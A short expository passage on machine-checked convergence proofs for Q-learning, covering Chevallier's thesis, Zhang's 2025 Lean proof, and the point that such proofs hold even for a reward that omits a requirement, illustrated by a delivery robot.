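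Proving that a learning algorithm finds the optimum is harder, because the algorithm learns from random experience. Chevallier's thesis proves Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about random sequences that approach a limit, and describes a proof for Q-learning as very close. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) argues that a substantial gap remained. In the common form of Q-learning, the step size shrinks with the total time rather than with the number of visits to each state-action pair, so the proof must also show that every pair gets enough updates. Zhang completed a proof in Lean using a different method. It covers learners that keep a table of values in a finite MDP and choose actions by a fixed policy.

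Zhang gives a good reason for checking such proofs by machine. A peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm contained a major result that its erratum showed to be entirely wrong. But these theorems hold for any real-valued reward, including one that omits a requirement. If the delivery robot earned 10 for each delivery and nothing else, a learner that met Zhang's conditions would certainly converge to values that favour the wet corridor.
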